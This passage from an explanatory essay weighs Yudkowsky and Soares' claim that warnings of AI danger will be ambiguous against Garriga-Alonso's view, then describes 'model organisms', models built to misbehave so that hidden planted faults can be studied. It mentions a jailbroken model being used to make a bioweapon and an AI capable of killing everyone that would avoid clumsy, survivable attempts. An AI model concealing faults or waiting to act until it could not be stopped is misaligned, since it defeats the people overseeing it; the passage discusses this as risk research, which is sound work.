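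Yudkowsky and Soares also expect warnings to be ambiguous. They think an AI capable of killing everyone wouldn't make a clumsy attempt that people could survive and study, so any visible disaster would probably come from a weaker system. People might then learn the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used a jailbroken model to make a biological weapon, companies could blame the terrorist, or argue that a smarter model would have recognized the trick. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the Covid-19 pandemic didn't lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though many experts thought a laboratory leak might have caused it.

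Their argument depends on dangerous abilities arriving before developers have had enough survivable failures to learn from, while Garriga-Alonso's depends on the reverse. The three problems don't show which argument is right, because today's failures all came from systems that people could switch off.

Researchers can still prepare for hidden faults by studying "model organisms", models set up to misbehave under controlled conditions. When researchers plant a fault themselves, they know what it is and can check whether another team's methods find it. This gives the problem a clear test, so a surge of effort could make progress on it, at least until models develop faults that nobody has thought to plant.
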